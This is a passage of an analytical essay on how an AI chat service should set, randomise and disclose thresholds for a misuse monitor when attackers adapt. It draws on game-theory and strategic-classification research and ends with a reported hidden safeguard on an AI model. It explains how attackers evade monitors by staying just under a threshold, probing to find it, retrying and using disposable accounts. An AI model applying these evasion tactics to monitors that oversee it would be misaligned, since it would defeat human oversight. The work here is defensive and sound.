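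The college can raise its bar by the full amount because honest applicants buy books too, but most harmless users of a chat service don't know they are close to a threshold. If they did, and could also lower their scores by 0.5, a threshold of 1.83 would flag the same 10,000 harmless conversations as before, but another 24,000 people a day would have to reword something innocent.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of effort the social burden, defined as the average effort that people who deserve to be accepted would need to make to get accepted. Under mild assumptions about this effort, they prove that the social burden rises whenever an institution becomes more accurate than it would be with the cutoff that ignores gaming. The best cutoff for an institution that commits to one is also the most burdensome cutoff worth considering.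 Equilibria without commitment include milder cutoffs, so commitment can increase the burden on honest people.

Raising the cutoff to guard against gaming also burdens some groups more than others. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff widened the gap between what the two groups had to do to qualify. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap also widens if the groups have identical scores but one finds it harder to change them.

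A monitor can have the same effect. Suppose security researchers' harmless conversations have a mean score of 1, while ordinary harmless conversations have a mean of 0. Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.83 raises the share flagged from 1% to 3.4% for ordinary conversations and from 9% to 20% for the researchers' conversations. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a training method that lets an institution give up some accuracy to reduce such burdens.

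### The equilibrium ROC curve

A fixed limit of 0.5 is crude, because attackers usually decide how much disguise is worth the trouble. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) lets the attacker choose a new distribution of harmful scores. The attacker minimises the detection rate plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the original, so a high λ penalises disguise heavily.

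Consider first a "passive" detector, which ignores the disguise. The attacker's best response is to multiply the probability of every score above the threshold by e^(−1/λ), and then scale up all the probabilities, above and below the threshold, by one common factor so that they add up to 1 again. If the original detection rate was D, the new one is

D × e^(−1/λ) / (D × e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D).

Scores for harmless activity don't change, so the false positive rate stays the same. Plotting the new detection rate against the false positive rate gives the equilibrium ROC curve, which shows the trade-off the operator faces once attackers adapt. These are three points on that curve for the chat service.

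| False positive rate | No disguise | λ = 5 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 71% | 52% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 41% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |

When disguise is cheap, as in the last column, the monitor catches almost nothing but raises as many false flags as ever.

Hu and colleagues also model a "proactive" detector, which predicts how the attacker will distort the data and adjusts its rule accordingly. Its equilibrium curve lies above the passive detector's but below the curve without an attacker. They illustrate this with 25,193 network connection records from 1999, using only one feature, whether a login had failed. Nearly half the records were intrusions, a far higher share than in a service where 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. In the proactive model, the attacker can also alter normal users' data, which someone typing into a chat window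 can't do.

### Attackers who settle for less

A weaker attack does less damage but is harder to spot. Suppose an attacker on the chat service can choose any strength x between 0 and 1. The damage is proportional to x, and the average score is 3x. If being caught carries no penalty, the attacker chooses the x that maximises x times the chance of getting through. At a threshold of 2.33, that is about 0.62.

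Detection then falls from 75% to 33%, but damage rises less than that drop suggests. The 67 attacks that get through do as much damage as 42 full-strength attacks, compared with 25 before the attackers adapted and 100 without a monitor. An operator minimising total loss should raise its threshold slightly, from 2.27 to about 2.39, because each extra miss now does less harm.

Heasler, Wood and Reichmuth (2007) found a similar compromise in *Game Theoretic Evaluation of Threat Detection Problems*, a study of checkpoints that screen cargo for weapons. When a larger weapon would do more damage but give a stronger signal, the adversary's best choice was an intermediate size. A better detector made the adversary choose a smaller weapon but reduced the operator's expected loss by only about 2%.

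They solve for the minimax rule, which minimises the operator's loss against the worst thing the adversary could do. This treats the contest as zero-sum, meaning the adversary gains whatever the operator loses. The adversary's best mix of options is called the least favourable distribution, and they argue that any evaluation of a detector should include it.

Minimax rules can require a very high false-alarm rate. In the paper's main example, a missed weapon costs $1 trillion and a needless inspection costs $1,000. The best rule detains about 43% of harmless containers, which would be unrealistic at most checkpoints, according to the paper.

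Their most useful advice is never to set the threshold above the weakest signal the adversary can produce. Suppose attackers on the chat service can choose their scores exactly but can't go below 2.5. A threshold of 2.5 catches all of them and raises about 6,200 false flags a day, while a threshold of 2.6 catches none. If reviewers can read only 1,000 conversations a day, they should read a random sixth of those scoring 2.5 or more, which catches about a sixth of the attacks. Reading the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations would catch no attacks. In the cargo example, an ordinary threshold with a false alarm rate below 5% did worse than choosing containers at random. A related approach is to choose randomly among several thresholds.

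The zero-sum assumption fits terrorists better than fraudsters, who want money and don't care how many hours a bank wastes on false alarms. A bank that plans for an attacker who wants to maximise its losses could end up inspecting far too much.

### When the operator misjudges the attackers

All these answers depend on what attackers want and fear, and operators rarely know either. Overestimating how much attackers fear the penalty does far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the operator thinks the penalty is worth 3 to attackers and sets the threshold at 3.67, but it's really worth 2. The monitor then catches 25% of attacks when deterrence would take 33%, so all 100 attackers try, 75 get through, and the daily loss is about 75,100 instead of a few hundred. If the operator thinks the penalty is worth 1 when it's really worth 3, the operator sets the threshold at 3.00 and wastes about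 1,230 reviews. An unsure operator should therefore choose a lower threshold than its best guess suggests.

Attackers also differ in how much they have to lose. Someone using a stolen account may lose nothing when the company closes it. In the next table, some of the 100 attackers face no penalty and the rest face a penalty of 3.

| Attackers with nothing to lose | Best threshold | False flags a day | Daily loss |
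|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | about 120 | about 120 |
| 10 | 3.03 | about 1,200 | about 6,300 |
| 50 | 2.50 | about 6,200 | about 21,600 |
| All 100 | 2.27 | about 11,700 | about 34,900 |

Just ten attackers who will keep trying are enough to move the threshold most of the way from 3.67 to 2.50. Deterring the others is then almost a side effect, because a threshold only strict enough to deter them would let too many of the ten through. The cost rule is still right, provided the base rate counts only the attackers who will keep trying.

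In the cargo study, the miss rate needed to deter the adversary depends heavily on how much the operator gains from capturing a weapon. If a capture is worth nothing beyond preventing the damage, a checkpoint has to miss fewer than one weapon in a billion. If it is worth another $10 million, because the adversary loses the weapon and perhaps the network behind it, a miss rate of one in 100,000 is enough. Heasler and colleagues think that real detectors can't achieve the first rate but that a good one could achieve the second.

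Rough estimates of attackers' costs may be better than none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature, such as removing a link, and deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs. It still outperformed a standard classifier, even when spammers gamed the system only a little. But the spammers' responses were simulated, and Hardt and colleagues describe the cost figures as rather arbitrary.

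In some settings, the operator only needs to know which attack has the lowest cost to the attacker. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) study an attacker who picks a distribution, each with its own cost, and generates a series of observations from it. As the series gets longer, the defender's errors shrink as fast as if the attacker always used the lowest-cost distribution. The proof assumes that one distribution has a strictly lower cost than the others, and that the others are sufficiently unlike normal behaviour. A well-disguised attack might not meet the second assumption.

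An operator can also try to learn the costs by changing the threshold and watching how attackers respond. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) does this for an operator who knows neither people's true features nor their costs of changing them. It compares the operator's average loss with that of the best fixed classifier, accounting for how people would have responded to that classifier. Some later work still assumes the costs are known, including *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023).

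Patient attackers make this kind of learning harder. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers people who care about future rounds as well as the current one. An attacker who expects to return might hold back while the operator is experimenting, making a high threshold look like an effective deterrent, then attack once the operator has settled on it.

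## Does it help to make the threshold random?

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can send the strongest attack that stays below it. If the operator instead draws the threshold at random from a chosen distribution, a stronger attack is more likely to be detected. This holds even if the attacker knows the distribution, as long as they don't know the latest draw.

### A game in which both sides pick a threshold

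Lisý and colleagues modelled this as a game. The defender picks a threshold between 0 and 1. The attacker also picks a number and sends the strongest attack that a monitor with that number as its threshold would miss. If the attacker's number is no higher than the defender's, the attack gets through and the attacker earns a reward that grows with the attack's strength. Otherwise, the attacker incurs a penalty. The attacker can also choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero. The defender incurs losses from false positives, from missed attacks by attackers who don't adapt, and from every adaptive attack that gets through.

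Against a fixed threshold, the attacker picks the same number and always gets through. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the defender never catches an attacker who adapts. Fixed thresholds could deter attackers in the earlier examples only because those attackers couldn't fully control their scores.

One example from the paper can be worked by hand. A threshold of t has a false positive rate of 1 − t, so a threshold of 0 flags everything. The detection rate is twice the false positive rate, up to 100%. False positives and ordinary misses each have a loss of 1, so the total loss is 1 − t for thresholds up to 1/2 and t for higher ones. If nobody adapted, the best threshold would be 1/2, with a loss of 0.5. But the example also has twice as many adaptive attackers as ordinary ones, and they add a loss of 2 whenever they get through.

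Any fixed threshold above 0 lets the attackers through, for a total loss of at least 2.5. The best fixed threshold is therefore 0, which flags everything and gives a total loss of 1.0.

Now let the defender draw the threshold at random, and write D(t) for the probability that it is t or lower. A successful attack at level t is worth 1 + t to the attacker, and the penalty is 1. For a smooth distribution, the attack is worth, on average,

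(1 − D(t)) × (1 + t) − D(t) × 1.

This is zero when D(t) = (t + 1)/(t + 2). The defender follows that formula from 0 up to 1/2 and puts all the remaining probability at 1/2. The threshold is 0 with probability 0.5, exactly 1/2 with probability 0.4, and somewhere in between with probability 0.1. An attack at 1/2 gets through with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. Weaker attacks are also worth zero, and the monitor always catches stronger ones, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking.

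The defender's expected cost has one part for each part of the distribution:

0.5 × 1 + ∫ (1 − t)/(t + 2)² dt + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.50 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.78,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/2. That is 22% less than the best fixed threshold costs. Two thresholds are enough for most of the saving. Using 0 with a probability of 60% and 1/2 with a probability of 40% also removes any gain from attacking, and costs 0.80. Lisý and colleagues prove that every further threshold between the two lowers the cost a little more, so the exact optimum needs infinitely many.

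They also computed the best strategies for ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector. When the defender committed to a distribution, costs were 5% to 20% lower than with the best fixed threshold, averaging 15% lower over 34 curves. In equilibrium without commitment, the reduction was smaller, at 0.5% to 14% with an average of 9%, mainly because the attacker then randomises too. In the password-guessing example, the defender used the ordinary cost-minimising threshold 54% of the time, and the lower thresholds in the mixture made the attacker reduce the attack's strength by more than half. Using only two thresholds again achieved much of the cost reduction.

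These savings were calculated for an attacker who responds perfectly, and Lisý and colleagues didn't test them on live attackers. Some of the computed strategies would also be hard to run. In the password-guessing example, about one draw in seven gave a threshold that flags nearly 80% of harmless activity.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) randomised the classifier itself and tested it against simulated evasion in spam filtering and in detecting malware hidden in PDF files. Their method gave a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier classifiers designed to resist evasion, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in its design.

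### Two thresholds on the chat service

Suppose attackers on the chat service can control their scores exactly. An attack of strength x, between 0 and 1, scores 3x. It is worth x to the attacker and does x times as much harm as 1,000 false flags. An attacker who is caught loses 1. There are 100 attackers a day, as before, and each makes one attempt.

| Threshold | Strength attackers choose | False flags a day | Daily loss |
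|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2.23 (the best fixed threshold) | 74% | about 12,900 | about 87,200 |
| 1.5 with probability 25%, otherwise 3.09 | 50% | about 17,500 | about 67,500 |
| Spread between 1 and 3 with probability 33%, otherwise 3.09 | 33% | about 17,800 | about 51,100 |

In the second row, a half-strength attack stays just below 1.5 and always gets through, so it is worth 0.5 to the attacker. A full-strength attack gets through three times in four and is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Attackers are indifferent between the two, and the table assumes they choose the weaker one. To make sure they do, a real operator should use the strict threshold slightly more than a quarter of the time.

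The monitor catches no attackers, as with the fixed threshold. The loss falls because attackers send weaker attacks, but the operator gets about 4,600 more false flags a day.

Engineers also mix thresholds to repair a dent in an ROC curve. Choosing at random between the thresholds on either side of the dent gives a better average detection rate for the same false positive rate. Lisý and colleagues point out that this standard repair isn't valid against adaptive attackers, who respond to the two thresholds in use and not to their average.

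### Choosing the distribution

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) explains why an equilibrium usually has to be random, as in the inspection game. Attackers would evade any rule the defender always used, and the defender would flag any attack the attackers always sent.

Dritsoula and colleagues study a defender who can use any rule for sorting behaviour into "attack" and "normal". With 100 possible behaviours, there are about 10³⁰ such rules. They prove that the defender can do just as well with only 101 of them, each of which flags everything that would earn an attacker more than some amount. This is because, in equilibrium, a more rewarding attack is never less likely to be detected, and choosing randomly among these thresholds, with the right probabilities, can produce any pattern of that kind.

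The probability of each threshold depends mainly on how much the attacker's reward rises there. In one example, an attacker decides how many times to attack a server. Each extra attack adds 1 to the attacker's reward, and detection subtracts 120. The defender gives most of the thresholds it randomizes over a probability of 1/120 each. One more attack then raises the chance of detection by 1/120, which subtracts 1 on average and cancels the gain.

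A score for how unusual or suspicious something looks may therefore be the wrong thing to randomise over. If two conversations look equally suspicious but one would be far more useful to an attacker, the monitor should flag that one more often.

Dritsoula and colleagues also prove that, whatever the attacker does, the defender's expected payoff is never lower than in equilibrium, so careless or irrational attackers don't leave the defender worse off. But the model assumes that attackers keep their reward even when the defender detects them. That assumption fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but not spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it.

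Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop that assumption and let the defender be unsure which type of attacker it faces. The defender decides on the most that each type should be able to gain on average, G. For one type of attacker, the probability of flagging an item is then

(gain if missed − G) / (gain if missed + loss if caught),

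or zero if that is negative. With several types, the defender uses the highest of their probabilities. To put this into practice, it draws a number evenly between 0 and 1 and flags the item if its flag probability is at least that high.

They illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments, replacing the real frauds with simulated adaptive ones. A fraudster gains the amount of the payment if the bank misses it and loses nothing if caught, so the flag probability is 1 − G/amount. When blocking an honest payment cost the bank 0.6% of its value, the bank flagged about 90% of €700 payments, which implies a G of about €70. The bank would then flag about 30% of €100 payments and none below €70. A fraudster would make about €70 on average from attempting either a €100 or a €700 payment. When a false alarm cost 7.4% of the payment, the bank flagged only about 10% of €700 payments.

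The same pattern appears in work on industrial control systems, where detectors check for sensor tampering. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021), the operator chooses among six thresholds, which range from one false alarm every 10 time steps on average to one every million. In one scenario, the operator never uses the strictest threshold. It uses the second strictest and the most lenient a third of the time each, and the other three for the rest. An attack that only the most lenient threshold would miss does three times as much damage as one that all five thresholds in use would miss, but it succeeds only a third as often.

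Roussillon and Loiseau also give a method for learning G while the monitor is running, without knowing how common attacks are, what harmless traffic looks like or how common each type of attacker is. Over T items, the method's total extra loss compared with the best fixed strategy grows only in proportion to √T, so the average extra loss per item shrinks towards zero. This bound on the loss doesn't get worse as the number of possible inputs grows, whereas a simpler method's bound becomes meaningless when items have many features.

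This method would be hard to use on a chat service, where most conversations go unread. It assumes that the operator learns the truth about every item afterwards, including which type of attacker sent it, and already knows what each type gains and loses.

### How often to draw a new threshold

The operator can draw a new threshold for each conversation, each account or each period, such as a day. The choice determines what an attacker gains by trying again. The next table shows the chance that at least one of three full-strength attacks gets through on the chat service when the threshold is 1.5 with probability 1/4 and 3.09 otherwise. It assumes the operator doesn't close accounts after a flag.

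| New draw for each | Three tries on one account in one day | One try on each of three accounts in one day | One try a day on one account for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Account | 75% | 98% | 75% |
| Day | 75% | 75% | 98% |

Drawing a new threshold for every conversation is the weakest way to randomize against an attacker who can keep trying. If a flag has no consequences for the attacker, they can resend the same full-strength attack until it gets through, so the strict threshold only delays it. If each flag reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, retrying until the attack succeeds is worth about 0.67, more than the 0.5 from a safe half-strength attack. The operator would have to use the strict threshold a third of the time instead of a quarter to make the two options equally attractive. That would raise the daily loss from about 67,500 to 72,900, still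 less than with the best fixed threshold.

Repetition also lets attackers average out the randomness. If an attacker sends a message 100 times, the share of flagged copies estimates its true flag rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Learning the threshold's distribution this way does little harm, because the calculations already assume that attackers know it. Flag rates do more harm by revealing which messages score lower. With a fixed threshold, two rewordings that both score above it are flagged every time, so the attacker can't tell which is closer to passing. With a threshold drawn from a wide range for every conversation, the monitor might flag one 60% of the time and the other 40%, and 100 probes of each would normally reveal the difference. But those probes would draw about 100 flags in total, so this works only if the attacker can be flagged that often without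 serious consequences.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning defences in general. It finds that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness and can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who tries repeatedly. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, both in use and in testing.

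Keeping one threshold for each account prevents retries on that account, but it gives the attacker time to find the threshold. A single probe with a score between 1.5 and 3.09 would show which of the two thresholds applies. With more possible thresholds, the attacker would have to search, learning from each probe only whether its score was above or below the threshold. Someone who can open accounts freely can then discard the strict accounts and attack from the lenient three quarters. Drawing one threshold per account is therefore most useful where accounts are hard to replace, as at a bank that checks its customers' identities.

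If one threshold is drawn each day for all accounts, attackers can't get a more lenient one by opening extra accounts, but one attacker's discovery of the day's threshold helps all the others. Suppose attackers learn each morning whether the day's threshold is strict or lenient. They send half-strength attacks on strict days and full-strength attacks on lenient days, and the average daily loss rises to about 105,000. The average loss is 87,200 with the best fixed threshold and would be 100,000 with no monitor.

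Umsonst and colleagues, who study a threshold redrawn each period, avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can't work out the current threshold from the sensor data and finishes the attack before the next draw. They consider these assumptions reasonable for a large plant, where changing the settings is expensive and so rare. The assumptions are less reasonable for a chat service that visibly refuses flagged requests.

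### Similar users, different treatment

About 65,800 harmless conversations a day score between 1.5 and 3.09 on the chat service. If the threshold is drawn anew for each conversation, the monitor flags about a quarter of them, although many of the rest have practically the same score. The flagged users have done nothing to deserve different treatment, and anyone explaining the decision to them honestly would have to mention chance.

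Drawing the threshold once for each account makes this worse, because the same people get the strict threshold every time. Someone with 100 harmless conversations a month would get about seven flags a month on a strict account and about one every ten months on a lenient one. A daily draw treats everyone alike on any given day, but reviewers would get about 66,800 false flags on strict days and 1,000 on lenient ones, which few teams could handle.

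Closing accounts at random would be very hard to defend, but reviewing conversations at random is much easier to accept, as with random customs checks, because a harmless user loses little beyond some privacy. The chat service could review every conversation scoring above 3.09 and a random quarter of those scoring between 1.5 and 3.09, and close an account only after a reviewer had confirmed the harm. This flags the same share of conversations at each score as drawing a new random threshold for every conversation.

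The review would have to happen before the attack did its damage, or at least lead to a penalty that attackers care about. The operator should also have software make and record the draws. Otherwise, an auditor couldn't tell a random choice from a reviewer's prejudice.

### When a fixed threshold is as good or better

The gains on the chat service came from assuming that attackers control their scores exactly. In the earlier example of attackers who settle for less, they controlled only the average score, and no random threshold can beat the best fixed one, which was about 2.39. Attackers respond to 2.39 by choosing a strength of about 0.64. Against attacks of that strength, 2.39 is also the threshold with the lowest loss, so mixing in any other threshold would increase the loss. Attackers could do even more damage by choosing a different strength to suit the mixture. The unpredictable score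 already has the effect of a random threshold, because attackers can't be sure of staying just below the line.

If rewording a message changes its score unpredictably and attackers can't check the result, a random threshold may only add false flags and complaints. An operator should therefore find out how precisely attackers can control their scores before randomising the threshold.

Randomising can also be pointless when attacks do little damage compared with false alarms. In the game Umsonst and colleagues study, an equilibrium with a random threshold exists only if the expected damage at the most lenient threshold is at least as large as the extra cost of false alarms from switching to the next most lenient one. Otherwise, the operator should always use the most lenient threshold.

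Some operators might prefer to switch at random between two different monitors. Vorobeychik and Li analysed this for an attacker who studies the service's verdicts and then designs an input to get past one of the two. The best defence is to use each monitor half of the time, whatever their accuracy. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, so two monitors that disagree on 10% of inputs would let 95% of these attacks through. Accurate monitors tend to agree, so switching helps less as the monitors improve. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend choosing bad monitors for the sake of disagreement. Switching also doesn't stop an attacker who can find an input that both monitors miss.

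They reach a different conclusion about indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs instead of one carefully chosen input. The operator should usually keep to the more accurate monitor against these attacks. Real attacks fall between the two extremes. They consider spam closer to the indiscriminate kind and phishing messages written for a particular victim closer to the targeted kind.

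Random thresholds are most dangerous when a single success is enough for the attacker. The mixture on the chat service works by making half-strength attacks as attractive as full-strength ones. Suppose that anything weaker than full strength is useless, as it might be to someone who needs a complete set of instructions. A fixed threshold of 3 would catch all 100 full-strength attacks and raise about 1,350 false flags a day. With the mixture of 1.5 and 3.09, each attacker has a 75% chance of success. Attacking is worthwhile even with a penalty of 1, so about 75 attacks a day would get through and the daily loss would be about 92,500. The operator could avoid this by randomizing only among thresholds of 3 or lower, but any threshold below 3 would raise more false flags without catching more attacks.

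## Should the threshold be kept secret?

An operator can hide the threshold, the scoring rule, or the fact that the monitor acted. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has hidden the first two since about 1970, but it doesn't hide audits from the people it audits. Its computers score individual tax returns for how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and staff screen the highest-scoring ones. Taxpayers know that the score exists, but the IRS doesn't publish the formula or the cutoff. A 1981 law lets it withhold both if disclosure would seriously impair tax collection.

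### The case for publishing

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe. With a penalty of 3, a threshold of 3.67 deterred all 100 of the chat service's attackers because they knew it would catch 25% of attacks. If the operator keeps the threshold secret and attackers think it catches only 10%, they all attack, 75 get through, and the daily loss rises from about 120 to about 75,100. An operator therefore gains by disclosing the threshold if it is stricter than attackers expect, and by keeping it secret if it is more lenient. But attackers who understand this will take secrecy as a sign of leniency.

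Secrecy also makes it hard for an operator to commit to a threshold. Commitment helps the operator only if attackers believe it, and they can't tell whether the operator has raised a secret threshold after a month without attacks. To earn that belief without publishing the threshold, the operator could have an outside auditor confirm that the monitor catches at least 25% of realistic attacks. Attackers would then know their odds of being caught, but not how to word a message to avoid it.

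Announcements change what people do, though not always in the intended direction. In 1995 Minnesota's tax authority sent letters telling randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit*, found that low- and middle-income recipients then reported more income than a comparison group. High-income recipients reported less, perhaps because they expected to negotiate with an auditor and started with a low offer.

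Secrets also leak. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a similar warning about classifiers from Hardt and colleagues: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem."

Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, the key, and a threshold resembles a key because the operator can change it without rebuilding the monitor. But it's a very weak key. A modern cipher key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, while an attacker who can phrase a request in 100 ways has only 101 possible thresholds to consider and needs seven probes to find the right one.

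A secret threshold can still reduce losses substantially until one attacker finds it and shares it. When attackers control their scores exactly and their full-strength attacks score 3, knowing that the threshold is 2.5 lets them send attacks at about 83% strength. All of these get through, and the daily loss is about 89,500. If the attackers know only that the threshold is between 2 and 3, with every value equally likely, their best choice is to score just below 2. Their attacks are then at about 67% strength, and the daily loss falls to about 72,900.

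### Saying where the checks are

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to work out when an examiner should announce what a test will cover. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a ticket costs a driver 100. If the police hide, a driver who speeds over any given mile has a 10% chance of a ticket, so the average loss is 10. Hiding therefore deters all speeding when speeding over a mile is worth 5 to the driver. When it is worth 20, hiding deters nobody, but announcing which 10 miles are watched deters speeding on those 10.

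It is better to hide what the police will check when the penalty, averaged over everything they might check, outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. If there are too few checks for that, it is better to announce them. Lazear concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, while more able students do better with a vaguer standard.

A review team faces a similar choice. Suppose harmful requests fall into 100 equally common kinds, attackers give up if they face a 25% chance of being caught, and the team can read only a tenth of the conversations. Spreading the reviews evenly deters nobody. If the team announces that it will read every conversation of ten kinds, it deters the attackers who want those ten. With the same effort, it could announce that it will read a random quarter of the conversations of 40 kinds and deter the attackers who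 want any of the 40.

Police can also concentrate their effort in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of especially heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. The same effort spread evenly over the year might never be enough to deter anyone.

All of this assumes that people can't easily switch to activities that aren't checked. Someone seeking help might choose a kind of fraud that isn't on the list, or wait for the crackdown to end. A laboratory experiment on taxes shows the danger. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance* (2006), Alm and McKee told some participants that they would certainly be audited and others that they certainly wouldn't. Compliance rose in the first group but fell in the second, and overall compliance fell.

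### Hiding how the points are scored

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea that vagueness prevents gaming to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell what the examiners would test. More recent writers have proposed vagueness to stop English hospitals from gaming their published performance indicators.

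In the model of Ederer and colleagues, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer needs both done, but only the worker knows which is easier. Suppose the worker has ten hours and each hour on either task pays 2. The worker spends all ten hours on the easier task and earns 20. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task pays 3 an hour and which pays 1, and the worker learns the result only afterwards. Ten hours on the easier task pay either 30 or 10, while five hours on each pay 20 for certain. Both choices pay 20 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk will put time into both tasks unless one is much easier.

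The drawback is that the employer has to pay the worker more to accept a risky wage. Ederer and colleagues prove that at least one published scheme is better than the opaque one if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker minds risk too little to put effort into both tasks, or if the employer has little need for effort to be balanced between the tasks. The opaque scheme beats every published one in some limiting cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures performance accurately.

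For a monitor, the two tasks might be two features of a message that raise its score. An attacker who knows how much each feature counts will disguise whichever is easier to change, while a cautious attacker who doesn't know would have reason to disguise both. The operator doesn't have to compensate attackers for the extra risk, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But an attacker with hundreds of disposable accounts can spread the risk across them and has little reason to be cautious.

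The worker in this model also knows about the coin toss and what each side of the coin pays, so only the result is secret. The model therefore supports publishing the rule for drawing a random threshold while hiding the latest draw. It gives much less support to hiding the rule itself.

### When secrecy confuses honest people

Ghalme and colleagues study a bank that raises its cutoff because it expects applicants to game their features, but keeps the cutoff secret, so applicants have to guess it from the results of people they know. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guesses, minus its error rate when they respond to the real classifier.

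Their simulated population shows how many errors secrecy can cause. Applicants' scores follow a standard normal distribution, everyone above 0 deserves a loan, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 2. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 2, everyone above 0 reaches it and gets a loan, everyone below 0 gives up, and the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank hides the cutoff and applicants think it is 1.9, those between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and the bank turns them down. It wrongly rejects about 48% of all applicants because their guess was 0.1 too low. Guessing too high does much less harm. If applicants think the cutoff is 2.1, only the 4% who score between 0 and 0.1 wrongly give up.

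The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when simulated applicants learned from only a few examples, and it levelled off at about 30 points once they had around a hundred. On 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender, it was about 9 points with few examples and still about 4 points with 4,096. People who know few other borrowers suffer most, because they have the fewest examples to learn from.

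Ghalme and colleagues also prove that everyone whose result changes because of secrecy is someone the bank would have approved under a published rule and now rejects. The price of opacity is therefore

share of applicants wrongly rejected because of secrecy − share rightly rejected because of secrecy.

Hiding the classifier is certain to hurt if the combined share of these two groups is more than twice the error rate the same classifier would have if the bank published it. Otherwise, hiding it can help.

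On the chat service, keeping the threshold secret is probably better than publishing it. Most harmless users never adjust to the monitor, so the people who misjudge a secret threshold are nearly all attackers. Publishing could be better on a service for security researchers, who might reword legitimate questions to avoid a flag and would waste that effort if they guessed the threshold wrong.

### What is known about the secret audit formula

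Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy helps the IRS. That would require disclosing the formula to some taxpayers but not others, which the IRS has never done. Its secret will probably last longer than a chat service's, though. A taxpayer files one return a year and may wait much longer to learn whether it will be audited. Escaping an audit also reveals little, because the IRS audits fewer than 1% of individual returns and staff don't select every high-scoring one. At one probe a year, the seven-probe search would take seven years even if every answer were clear, and the IRS can revise the formula in the meantime.

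Honest taxpayers bear some of the cost of secrecy. Tax guides have long discussed whether claiming a home office attracts an audit, and anyone who gives up a legitimate deduction to avoid one pays extra tax because of a guess. It is unclear how many people do this.

### Reasons for the people who are flagged

Someone who doesn't know that a monitor acted can't appeal. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms to give that user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term the service relied on, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The duty covers demoting a post as well as removing it, but it doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam.

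None of this requires the service to publish its threshold. That seems sensible, because an exact score and threshold would help attackers but barely help an innocent person appeal. The rule and the passage that seemed to break it are far more useful in an appeal. However, the law was written for services that host users' content, and it applies less clearly to a chatbot's private answers.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

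Anthropic tried hiding a monitor's action from users when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Monitors screened requests for several kinds of misuse. If they flagged a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the service told the user. If they flagged a request to help build frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or modifying a small part of the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, the safety document published with the model, as saying that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

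Anthropic had therefore published the rule in outline but hidden both the threshold and the fact that the monitor had acted. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The safeguard could still have affected a large share of those organisations' traffic, roughly a third if each sent an average amount.

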